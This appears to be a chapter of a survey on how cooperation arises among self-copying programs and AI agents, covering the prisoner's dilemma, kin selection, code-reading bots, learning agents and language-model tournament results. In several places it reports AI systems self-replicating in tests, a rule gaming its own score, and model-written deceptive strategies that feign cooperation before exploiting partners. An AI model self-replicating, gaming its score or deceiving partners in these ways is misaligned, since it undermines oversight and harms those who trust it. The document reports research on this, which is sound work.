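In all of these simulations, a program leaves copies because it scored well in one game, and it stays where the researchers put it. Software outside a simulation can move, change its name or attack its partners, and it can spread for reasons unrelated to how it treats them. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that some AI systems could set up working copies of themselves in controlled tests. But a population grows only if additions outpace losses, as Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Outside such tests, people and companies still do most of the copying.

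### The model's assumptions

| What the model assumes | Self-copying software | Effect on reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| The same partners meet again | Programs on a shared service may meet thousands of times; a program that moves between computers may never come back | Frequent contact raises w, and moving on lowers it |
| Partners can recognise each other | A new name costs almost nothing | Changing names lowers w |
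| Neither can leave | Programs can usually deal with someone else | Helps victims and defectors alike |
| Neither can destroy the other | True only where the computer system enforces it | Force removes the threat of retaliation |
| Copies depend on the score in this game | Copies depend on running costs, demand and the ability to spread | Weakens selection for any way of treating partners |
| Variation is small and random | People and AI systems redesign programs on purpose | Helps good designers, whether they write reciprocators or exploiters |

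Moving and renaming both lower w, which must be at least 2/3 for tit-for-tat to resist invasion by any other strategy at Axelrod's payoffs. Suppose that two programs would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again, but that after each round there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them has moved away or taken a new name. The chance that a defector meets the partner it cheated, and that the partner recognizes it, is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below the 2/3 needed.

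A program that can rename itself does even better. Tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers, so a defector that takes a new name every round earns 5 points each time, or 50 over an expected ten rounds, while steady cooperation earns 30. The obvious defence is to defect against strangers at first, but this also punishes honest newcomers, and two tit-for-tat players that both open this way never start cooperating.

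Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, proposed a partial remedy. (This is Mark Miller, then at Xerox, not the economist John Miller.) Cryptography lets a program sign its messages so that others can check the signature but not forge it, and a computer system could use this to give each program a trademark. This would prevent impersonation, but a program could still abandon a bad name and register another, though it would have reason to keep a name with a long, good record.

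A thousand copies of a program can share one name, a complication that Axelrod's players never faced. If partners hold all the copies responsible for what any one of them does, the relevant w is the chance of meeting any copy again, which could be close to 1 even if no two individuals ever meet twice. But an altered copy can defect under the shared name and leave the others to face the retaliation.

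The freedom to leave can help reciprocity by letting a victim lose one round instead of many, but it can also hurt it by letting a defector leave before anyone retaliates. Miller and Drexler answer that a cheated customer warns others. Agencies that collect such reports put each seller into a repeated game with the whole community, so a defector gains by leaving only if it can reach new partners before the reports do.

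Force is a more serious problem for the model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents choose in each period whether to attack, and the game ends as soon as either does. Under that rule, a player in Axelrod's game could defect and never face retaliation. Even so, at w = 0.9, a program that defects and destroys its partner in the same round gets 5 points, while cooperating throughout would have earned 30. The program does better by destroying its partner only if the spoils are worth more than 25 points or other partners are easy to find.

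The assumption that a program's number of copies depends on its points fits worst. In Crawley and Tanaka's simplest model, a population grows if the chance that a member's attempt to add new members succeeds, times the number each success adds, is greater than the share of the population lost in the same period. If each success adds two members and a fifth of the population disappears each period, more than 10 per cent of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. This condition does not depend on how members treat their partners, which matters only when members work together and larger groups succeed more often. The group then has a critical size, above which it grows and below which it dies out, much as tit-for-tat needs a minimum share among defectors. This gives members a reason to cooperate with each other but not with outsiders.

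Deliberate redesign can also either help or hurt cooperation. Miller and Drexler observe that a species can rarely survive a change that hurts it at first and helps it later, because its rivals drive it out in the meantime, while an investor can fund a plan that loses money for years. Similarly, a designer could release a few hundred reciprocating programs among defectors and arrange for them to meet each other, forming a cluster that would seldom arise by chance. But a designer could also study the programs in use and write one that exploits them, as Gladstein did with Tester in Axelrod's second tournament.

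Software can check a copy against its original, and exact copying removes one kind of variation. The codes in DeDeo and Miller's simulation broke down because copying errors accumulated, so programs that cooperate only with each other might last much longer than the groups in that simulation did.

### What the rules reward

Whether programs can steal, forge a name or disappear depends largely on the system they run on. Miller and Drexler studied how the rules of such systems shape behaviour by comparing Axelrod's tournaments with living things, human markets and EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that evolved its own rules of thumb for solving problems. They then added their own system, a market in which the traders are programs.

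| System | What is copied | Source of variation | Measure of success | What the rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | Strategies | People redesigning entries between tournaments | Points | Being nice and retaliatory |
| Living things | Genes | Mutation | Biomass and energy | Teeth and armour |
| EURISKO | Rules of thumb | Other rules of thumb | A score for interestingness | Rules that reward themselves |
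| Human markets | Firms and business ideas | Inventors and entrepreneurs | Net worth | Being productive and wary |
| Proposed market of programs | Programs | People and programs | Net worth | Being productive and wary |

A predator takes what it needs by force, so its prey evolves defences and the predator evolves ways around them. Where nobody can steal, the only way to get something is to offer something for it. In the proposed market, the system would make theft impossible instead of just illegal. Programs would pay one another for services and computing time, and the successful ones could buy more processing power and make copies of themselves. Fraud would remain, because no system can understand and check every promise, so customers would have to be wary.

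They use EURISKO to warn against copying programs based on score. One of its rules reached the maximum score by listing itself as the creator of other rules that had scored well. Their remedy was a currency that programs can earn and spend but cannot create, so that a group of programs that only reward one another runs out of money. Voting has a similar problem because programs are easy to copy. If every program had a vote, they wrote, there would be vast numbers of programs that existed only to vote.

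Miller and Drexler also predicted that most moves would be cooperative in any open contest with Axelrod's rules. Later results on indirect invasion do not support this. Their argument about rules holds up better, but it makes good behaviour depend on somebody building and maintaining the system. A program that spreads between ordinary computers would not be subject to the system's rules.

### Copies as relatives

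Biology has an explanation of cooperation that needs no repeated meetings. Seventeen years before his paper with Axelrod, Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, analysed how natural selection acts on behaviour between relatives. A gene can spread by helping its carrier reproduce or by helping others who carry the same gene. The result, now called Hamilton's rule, is that helping spreads when

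r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the one helped, c is the cost to the helper (both counted in offspring) and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for identical copies. *The Meaning of Death*, a study of single-celled parasites that destroy themselves, points out that in an infection descended from one parasite, r is 1 and help is favoured whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

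The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. If the other player cooperates, a player who also cooperates scores 2 points less (3 instead of 5) and gives the other 3 points more. If the other player defects, a player who cooperates scores 1 point less and gives the other 4 more. With r = 1, selection favours cooperation in both cases, even if the players meet only once and cannot retaliate. Copies of a program therefore do not need tit-for-tat to cooperate with each other.

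Some evidence comes from artificial populations. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* evolved robots whose gene interactions broke several simplifying assumptions of Hamilton's rule, and the rule still predicted the outcomes. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), kin selection emerged among artificial agents whose only special ability was to tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart.

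Relatedness is a comparison, however. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the usual definition:

r = (chance that the partner shares the code − chance that a random member does) ÷ (1 − chance that a random member does).

If copies of a program make up 10 per cent of a population and 40 per cent of the partners that each copy meets, r is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and a benefit of 3 points counts as only 1, less than the cost of 2. If the copies make up 90 per cent of the population but meet at random, r is zero, because a copy that helps everyone helps other copies only in proportion to their numbers. To get the full value of 1, a program has to recognise copies and help only them. The handshakes that evolved in the Moran simulations were one way of doing this.

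Competition between copies is another limit. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* uses a version of Hamilton's rule that subtracts a separate cost for this competition. If one program gives up two future copies to help another make three more, the net gain is one copy. But if all of them run on a server with room for a fixed number, the extra copy can only replace another, and the gain disappears. The gain would remain if the programs could send copies elsewhere.

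Copies also diverge as companies retrain their models, users give them different instructions, and each copy builds up its own records. Hamilton's rule depends on whether two programs still share the code that makes them help. A copy altered only to stop helping would be nearly identical to the others and would still benefit from their help.

Some variation may even be deliberate. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that an AI system might make similar but imperfect copies of itself so that they do not all share the same vulnerabilities. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that systems that share model weights and infrastructure can all fail at once. Variation protects against this, but each difference between copies also makes kinship a weaker reason to cooperate.

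Identical code does not guarantee identical goals either. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness between artificial agents by their tasks and goals instead of their ancestry. Two copies of a negotiating program, one working for a buyer and the other for a seller, have a relatedness of 1 by ancestry but opposed tasks. If the owners replace any program that gives way to its own copies, they select against the altruism that Hamilton's rule predicts from shared ancestry.

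### Programs that read each other

A program can be sure that it is dealing with a copy of itself if it can read the other program. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, a computer runs both, and each program can compare the other's text with its own. Tennenholtz considers a program, which DeDeo's essay calls CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

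If both players submit a program that cooperates only when the opponent's text matches its own, both earn 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a single meeting. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

The text-matching program also spreads among defectors more easily than tit-for-tat does, because it never cooperates with a defector. It earns 1 point against each defector, as defectors do against each other, and 3 against each of its own copies, so two copies are enough to give it an advantage even when programs meet at random.

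Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. This extends the folk theorem to games played only once, and it likewise allows unfair outcomes. For example, the bargain described earlier, with 3.67 points for one player and 2 for the other, is an equilibrium if both players submit a program that always cooperates in one role, cooperates two times out of three in the other, and defects against any different program. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so players whose programs can read each other's code may still fail to cooperate.

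The text-matching program is brittle because it compares text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to a copy, which doesn't change what the copy does, is enough to make the original defect against it. Software that changes with every update would have the same problem, with version 1 and version 2 defecting against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved texts would help a little, but someone would have to decide in advance which texts to include.

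One program could instead run the other to see what it does. But if the other does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this loop with FairBot, the program from DeDeo's essay, which relies on proof instead of running its opponent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that two FairBots can reach a decision, even though each one's choice depends on a fact about the other.

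1. Call the statement that both FairBots cooperate S.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. Both programs search for such a proof, so each finds that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. S is then true.
3. The programs' own logical system can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves that if S has a proof, S is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. S therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

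The same argument does not produce mutual defection because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation, not of defection. If its logic is sound, no program can exploit it. It cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages and with some that use a different logical system.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues count as a waste of points. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but it exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues justify this by comparing such a cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate to make its host sicker but does not. Few people feel they owe the virus anything in return. The comparison works less well for a trusting person, whom PrudentBot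 would treat the same way.

They also show that no program is best against all others, since for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program. They add that their setting is artificial, since it assumes that code is exchanged with perfect reliability and allows searches that may take impractically long. The 2016 paper extended the approach to programs with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized the theory with computer-checked proofs, including one that a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with its own copy if that length is large enough.

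### Language models as readers

Proof works for small programs written for the purpose, but arbitrary code is harder to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in an open tournament in 2013, each program received its opponent's source code, and attempts to analyse it failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models can now predict some of a program's behaviour by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and tested whether they could predict if each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless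 string. Newer models would probably do better.

Imperfect reading can still support cooperation. Suppose reciprocators read each other before a single meeting, cooperate with any program they judge to be a reciprocator, and are right 88 per cent of the time. Two reciprocators paired with each other average about 2.87 points. A constant defector fools them 12 per cent of the time and averages 1.48 against them. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, reciprocators outscore the defector as long as they are right more than about 63 per cent of the time. But the programs in the test had not been written to deceive, so accuracy against disguised defectors could be much lower.

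Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model write the programs. Two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, then read the other's previous program and rewrote their own, ten times over. The copies were told to maximise their score, to do so without exploiting the other player, or to use deception where it helped. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first version. They became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which react to moves without reading code. Because every match had ten rounds, the programs could reciprocate without reading code, so the experiment did not test whether reading code can replace repeated play.

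The researchers then applied the replicator dynamics to the average scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents with cooperative instructions was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins and can take coins that lower the other player's score, the plain score-maximisers displaced both. So even with the same model and the same ability to read code, the outcome depended on the game and the starting mixture of agents.

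Other work does not use code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of one another's strategies. Glass wrote nine strategies as short prose documents and had a language model apply them. In his game, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, one player reads the other's document and then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. Both players in each pair take both roles. The strategy that shares only with those who would share with it scored highest, and the one that never shares scored lowest.

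The second-place strategy refused to share with anyone who was generous to takers, including the unconditional cooperator. This prevents unconditional cooperators from drifting into a reciprocating population, but it punishes the most generous players. The third-place strategy instead treated each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so the two strategies refused to share with each other.

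An AI agent's behaviour depends mostly on a neural network's weights, which its owner may keep secret and which are hard to interpret even when public. Hall suggested that an AI system could publish only the part of its code that defines its goals, but today's models have no such separate part. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied players with partial information about each other, such as that both belong to the same family of models. With no information, the players are in the ordinary single game, and both defect. In their experiments, the more information the programs had about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the more the replicator dynamics produced.

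## Learning programs and language models in the repeated game

In a simulation of copying, a strategy spreads because the programs that use it leave more copies. A program can also change its own strategy, usually through reinforcement learning, in which it tries moves and shifts towards those that have scored well. When two programs learn this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each trained only to raise its own total score, they usually end up defecting against each other. Language models, by contrast, already have ways of playing before the first round.

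### Why independent learners defect

Suppose a learner's partner cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates, and with probability b after the learner defects. Over a long match with Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation earns the learner 3a points a round, and steady defection earns 5b + (1 − b), or 1 + 4b. Cooperation earns more only if 3a is greater than 1 + 4b. Against tit-for-tat, where a is 1 and b is 0, cooperation earns 3 points a round and defection earns 1.

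However, a learning program starts out behaving more or less randomly. If a and b are both 1/2, the partner's moves don't depend on the learner's, and cooperation earns 1.5 points a round while defection earns 3. If a and b are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, cooperation earns more only one time in six. Two learning programs playing each other therefore both tend to learn defection early on, and each one's defection then makes cooperation less rewarding for the other. Once a falls below 1/3, steady cooperation earns less than steady defection even if the partner always punishes defection.

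Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that programs starting from random strategies learned to defect with high probability, even when they could calculate exactly how any small change in strategy would affect their expected total score. Later experiments have mostly had similar results. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), several studies using a range of learning methods found that the programs often ended up not cooperating.

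Foerster and his co-authors gave a diagnosis that has held up well. Each learner treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, even though the other is also learning and what it learns depends on how the first one plays.

### Learning with the partner's learning in mind

Their remedy changes what the learner tries to maximise. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' strategies, each a list of probabilities of cooperating, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's expected total score. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

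V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The new learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the small step that the partner is about to take to raise its own score.

Suppose the partner mostly defects. An ordinary learner gains almost nothing by becoming more likely to return cooperation, since there is little cooperation to return. But this change makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner, so the partner's next learning step moves further toward cooperation, which benefits the first player. Unlike the old rule, the new one takes this benefit into account.

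Foerster and his co-authors called the method LOLA, from the initials of the paper's title. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners came to play much like tit-for-tat. After one defected and the other cooperated, they were most likely to swap moves in the next round, as two tit-for-tat players would. A LOLA learner also outscored an ordinary learner it played against, and it had the highest average score in a round-robin contest with other learning methods. A player with an ordinary learner would therefore do better to switch to LOLA. A more elaborate learner that tried to exploit LOLA's anticipation gained nothing extra.

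These programs learned to reciprocate by maximising their own payoffs, whereas some earlier ones had reciprocity written in. But a LOLA learner needs its partner's objective and learning rule. The basic version also needs the partner's exact strategy, though another version estimates this from the partner's moves. When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly models the other as an ordinary learner.

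### Ordinary learners with varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got ordinary learners to cooperate without this machinery. Their programs were sequence models, the family of neural networks that includes language models, and could use the whole history of a match. Each match had 100 rounds. A program played half of its matches against another learner and half against simple opponents whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were chosen at random. It was not told which kind it was facing. Programs trained this way settled on cooperation with two learning algorithms and across ten repetitions.

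The researchers then took the process apart to find out why.

1. They trained a program only against the random opponents. It learned to work out within a match what kind of opponent it had and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that program and trained a new one against it. The new program learned to extort it, as Press and Dyson's strategies do with any partner that adapts to raise its own score.
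3. They let two trained extortioners play each other. Each one's pressure pushed the other towards cooperation, first within matches and then in what the programs learned from them.

Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the random opponents or told each program who its opponent was. Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, found that programs with more information about each other cooperated more. The results differ because the information had different effects. When programs can read each other, knowing the partner's type lets a program make its own cooperation conditional on that type. Weis and colleagues' programs, when not told who they were playing, had to watch their opponents' moves, which allowed the opponents to influence them.

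The result depends on the mixture of opponents, which the researchers chose. The game also had a fixed number of rounds, so players that reasoned backwards from the last round would defect throughout. The researchers' networks were apparently too small to exploit this, but larger ones might be able to.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that trial-and-error learners come to cooperate when they give weight to past experience and to future rewards. Learners that give little weight to either will probably defect. The review also describes "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", a strategy that learning programs found for themselves, which takes the last two rounds into account.

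Simple learners can also end up between mutual defection and the steady cooperation of two tit-for-tat players. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a Roth–Erev learner, which uses a rule from the 1990s that makes a move more likely the more it has earned. The learner cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds.

### Language models choosing one move at a time

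A language model does not start from random behaviour, because companies have already trained it on an enormous amount of text, including decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and then trained it further to behave as they want. The studies below tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers have released stronger models since, so the results apply to the models tested and do not show the limit of what language models can do.

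Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models from OpenAI and Google into small evolving populations with ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Each population had 24 players, two of each kind, and everyone played everyone else using Axelrod's payoffs. Strategies with high average scores then gained copies, and the process ran for five phases in total. Before every move, a model received the rules, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after the round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. It had to give a reason with each move.

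The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance is 10 per cent, w (the chance of another round) is 0.9, and when it is 25 per cent, w is 0.75. Both values are above the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs to resist invasion. When the chance of ending is 75 per cent, w is 0.25 and defection is the better choice.

| Chance of the match ending after a round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini copies, start and end | GPT-4o mini copies, start and end |
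|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 10%, with a random player put back in each phase | 84% | 87% | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 2, 16 | 2, 0 |

The two models played similarly in long matches and in opposite ways in short ones. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew to more than two-thirds of the population. The remaining players all used suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out. Gemini also had no standard competitor that always defected, because the ten standard strategies did not include always defect.

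Tit-for-tat won none of these tournaments. It finished with the two copies it started with in all three tournaments where matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, including one with the older models. A program that guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply did best in the long matches with the newer models, finishing with seven copies.

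Another tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The three language models cooperated in 93 to 96 per cent of rounds. After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Claude still finished with five copies out of 20, behind Gemini's six and ahead of GPT-4o mini's three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that each company's models have a persistent playing style. The contrast at 75 per cent is too large to be luck, but much of the rest could be, because they ran each tournament only once and a change from two copies to three in a population of 24 is weak evidence.

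### Tit-for-tat or plain cooperation

A high rate of cooperation does not show that a model reciprocates, because two players who always cooperate produce the same record as two tit-for-tat players, 3 points each in every round. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model earned 300 points over 100 rounds with a fixed partner, the score it would get if both sides cooperated throughout. Falcon and Gemma models earned 293 and 289.

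Shuffling partners helps separate the two explanations, because reciprocity depends on meeting the same player again. When the researchers shuffled the partners, Qwen still earned 300 points, Falcon 285 and Gemma 270. People who played under similar conditions averaged 212 points with a fixed partner and 157 with shuffled ones. These three models' cooperation apparently depends much less than people's on keeping the same partner.

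Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested reciprocity by asking each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. They called the moves L and R and avoided the usual language of the game. They asked each model each question 50 times. The table shows the percentage of cooperative answers, with tit-for-tat for comparison.

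| Player | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | about 0 | 54 | about 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

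All five models keep up mutual cooperation and usually or always retaliate against a partner that exploits them, but none plays tit-for-tat. GPT-4o uses grim trigger, and Llama's strategy is close to generous tit-for-tat. Claude uses a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only when it has just been exploited. GPT-5 is somewhere between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, and Gemini plays a less predictable version of win-stay, lose-shift.

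Forgiver has the same weakness as win-stay, lose-shift. A player who always defects scores as well against it as one who cooperates if the match never ends, and slightly better if the match will eventually end. Pal and colleagues accordingly found that all five strategies are Nash equilibria when the match never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's remain equilibria when the match has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round.

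*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* describes a much larger field, in which language models played 240 established strategies in a tournament like Axelrod's. The models did as well as the best of these strategies and sometimes better. They were nice, retaliatory, and generous. When an opponent changed strategy mid-match, they responded within a few rounds. This adaptability would help them score points that tit-for-tat misses against a player such as Random.

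### Models that write whole strategies

Some researchers had found that models asked for one move at a time missed obvious patterns in the history, such as an opponent copying the model's moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, instead had a model write complete strategies in ordinary language, which a separate step turned into code. Anyone can then inspect a strategy before using it.

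GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of three ways: in response to a direct request, by criticising and rewriting a first attempt, and for a disguised scenario such as a trade negotiation. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In some matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

The cooperative and neutral strategies were hard to tell apart. Both usually opened by cooperating and then played roughly like tit-for-tat, and they cooperated with each other in about 99 per cent of rounds. The aggressive strategies usually opened by defecting. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well against eleven standard strategies written by people, while the aggressive ones did poorly.

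Noise sharply lowered some of these strategies' scores. Claude's cooperative strategies, written in response to the direct request, averaged 2.99 points a round against each other without noise and 2.07 with it. GPT-4o's average fell from 3.00 to 2.62. Two players who always intended to cooperate would average 2.89 at this level of noise, so most of Claude's loss came from retaliation for mistakes.

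The researchers then ran a Moran process, in which high scorers are more likely to be copied, until one attitude had taken over a small population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the whole procedure in May 2026 with four newer models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. He asked each model in three ways, which gave twelve cases, and ran the Moran process 500 times for each case and condition with populations of 12.

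His main finding is that when the three attitudes started in equal numbers without noise, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve cases. Neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. With an aggressive majority and noise, aggressive strategies won up to 77 per cent of runs.

If only luck decided the winner, each attitude would win in proportion to its starting numbers, which gives a baseline for both figures. Aggressive strategies would then win 33 per cent of runs in the balanced populations and 67 per cent in those where they started with eight of the twelve places.

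| Starting population | Noise | Aggressive wins expected by luck | Aggressive wins across the twelve cases | Cases above luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | none | 33% | 2–27% | 0 |
| Equal numbers | 10% | 33% | 14–40% | 3 |
| Eight aggressive, two cooperative, two neutral | none | 67% | 12–65% | 0 |
| Eight aggressive, two cooperative, two neutral | 10% | 67% | 52–77% | 3 |

The 77 per cent is therefore only ten percentage points above chance. Without noise, selection worked against the aggressive strategies in all twelve cases, even when they started with a large majority. With noise, selection mostly had little effect in either direction. The same three cases were above chance in both noisy conditions, and all three involve Google's models.

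The highest figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised scenarios. Its aggressive strategies exploited the cooperative ones, earning 1.80 points a round against them while the cooperative ones earned 0.99. Its cooperative and neutral strategies also cooperated less well with each other than those of other models did, and the cooperative ones earned only 2.09 points a round against the neutral ones.

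In other cases the label "aggressive" is misleading. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones won 23 per cent of the balanced runs without noise, up from 2 per cent. Their score against each other rose from 1.0 points a round to 2.4, which is possible only if they had mostly stopped defecting in those games. A population taken over by them would therefore be fairly cooperative.

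The number of cases that cooperative strategies win is fragile for a similar reason. Cooperative and neutral strategies score nearly the same without noise, so which of the two takes over depends largely on drift.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) applied the same procedure to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, all from Chinese companies. This time GPT-5.4 Mini translated every model's strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill would not look like differences in strategy. Cooperative strategies led in six of twelve cases. When a DeepSeek model translated a sample of the strategies instead, the count rose to nine. Because the result depends so much on the translator, it is weak evidence about whether Chinese models are less cooperative than Western ones.

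The share of runs that aggressive strategies won is more reliable. With the direct request, equal numbers and no noise, it ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and averaged 5 per cent, the same as for the four Western models. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory matters more than the country. But he tested only one model from each laboratory, so the differences could equally be between individual models.

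Models can also improve their strategies over many rounds of revision. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, five models wrote programs, studied how these had done against a collection of earlier successful programs, and wrote better ones. They consistently found cooperative programs that beat the standard reciprocal strategies. They also produced deceptive programs that appeared cooperative at first, encouraged the other player to cooperate, and then exploited it. The procedure did not favour either outcome.

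### Calculation, training or memory

A model might cooperate because it has worked out that cooperating will raise its score, because its training made it agreeable, or because it has read that tit-for-tat won. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue for the first explanation, on the grounds that a model could not rely on remembered literature in tournaments with uncertain endings and other language models as opponents. They also examined a tenth of the nearly 32,000 reasons the models gave. About 95 per cent of Gemini's reasons mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 76 per cent of those from OpenAI's models.

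The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their moves. In the tournament where matches usually ended after one round, GPT-4o mini once wrote that there was a 75 per cent chance of the match ending, and that it would go on cooperating to build trust. It stated the probability correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Gemini's switch to defection is better evidence, because the payoffs favoured that change. Even so, a model could make the switch without calculating anything, by recalling the textbook rule that cooperation needs a long future.

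Pal and colleagues' experiments are more informative here, because they changed one feature of the game at a time.

- *The chance of the match ending.* They tried 1, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama kept the same strategy throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance rose, as they should.
- *The cost of cooperating.* They raised it in steps from nothing to the full value of the benefit it gave the partner. Claude played Forgiver at every step except the last. GPT-5 moved gradually from Forgiver to nearly always defecting.
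- *A known last round.* They told the models that a match would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the tenth round, and no model defected earlier.

Four of the five models did not defect in the last round, even though defecting was certain to raise their score, so their cooperation does not come from carefully calculating their own score. GPT-5 is a partial exception because it defected in the last round but did not apply the same reasoning to the ninth.

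The models clearly rely partly on memory of the literature. Willis and colleagues noticed in 2025 that the models wrote strategies from game theory even when the request described a trade negotiation without mentioning games. Pal and colleagues used neutral labels to hide the name of the game, but its payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 are probably the best-known numbers in the field. When they asked for strategies based on the last two rounds instead of one, a case on which much less has been published, those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still cooperative equilibria, but those of Gemini and Llama were not.

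None of the five models played tit-for-tat in the basic experiment, so any memory of the literature did not lead them simply to copy Axelrod's winner. The literature contains dozens of strategies, and different models seem to have settled on different ones.

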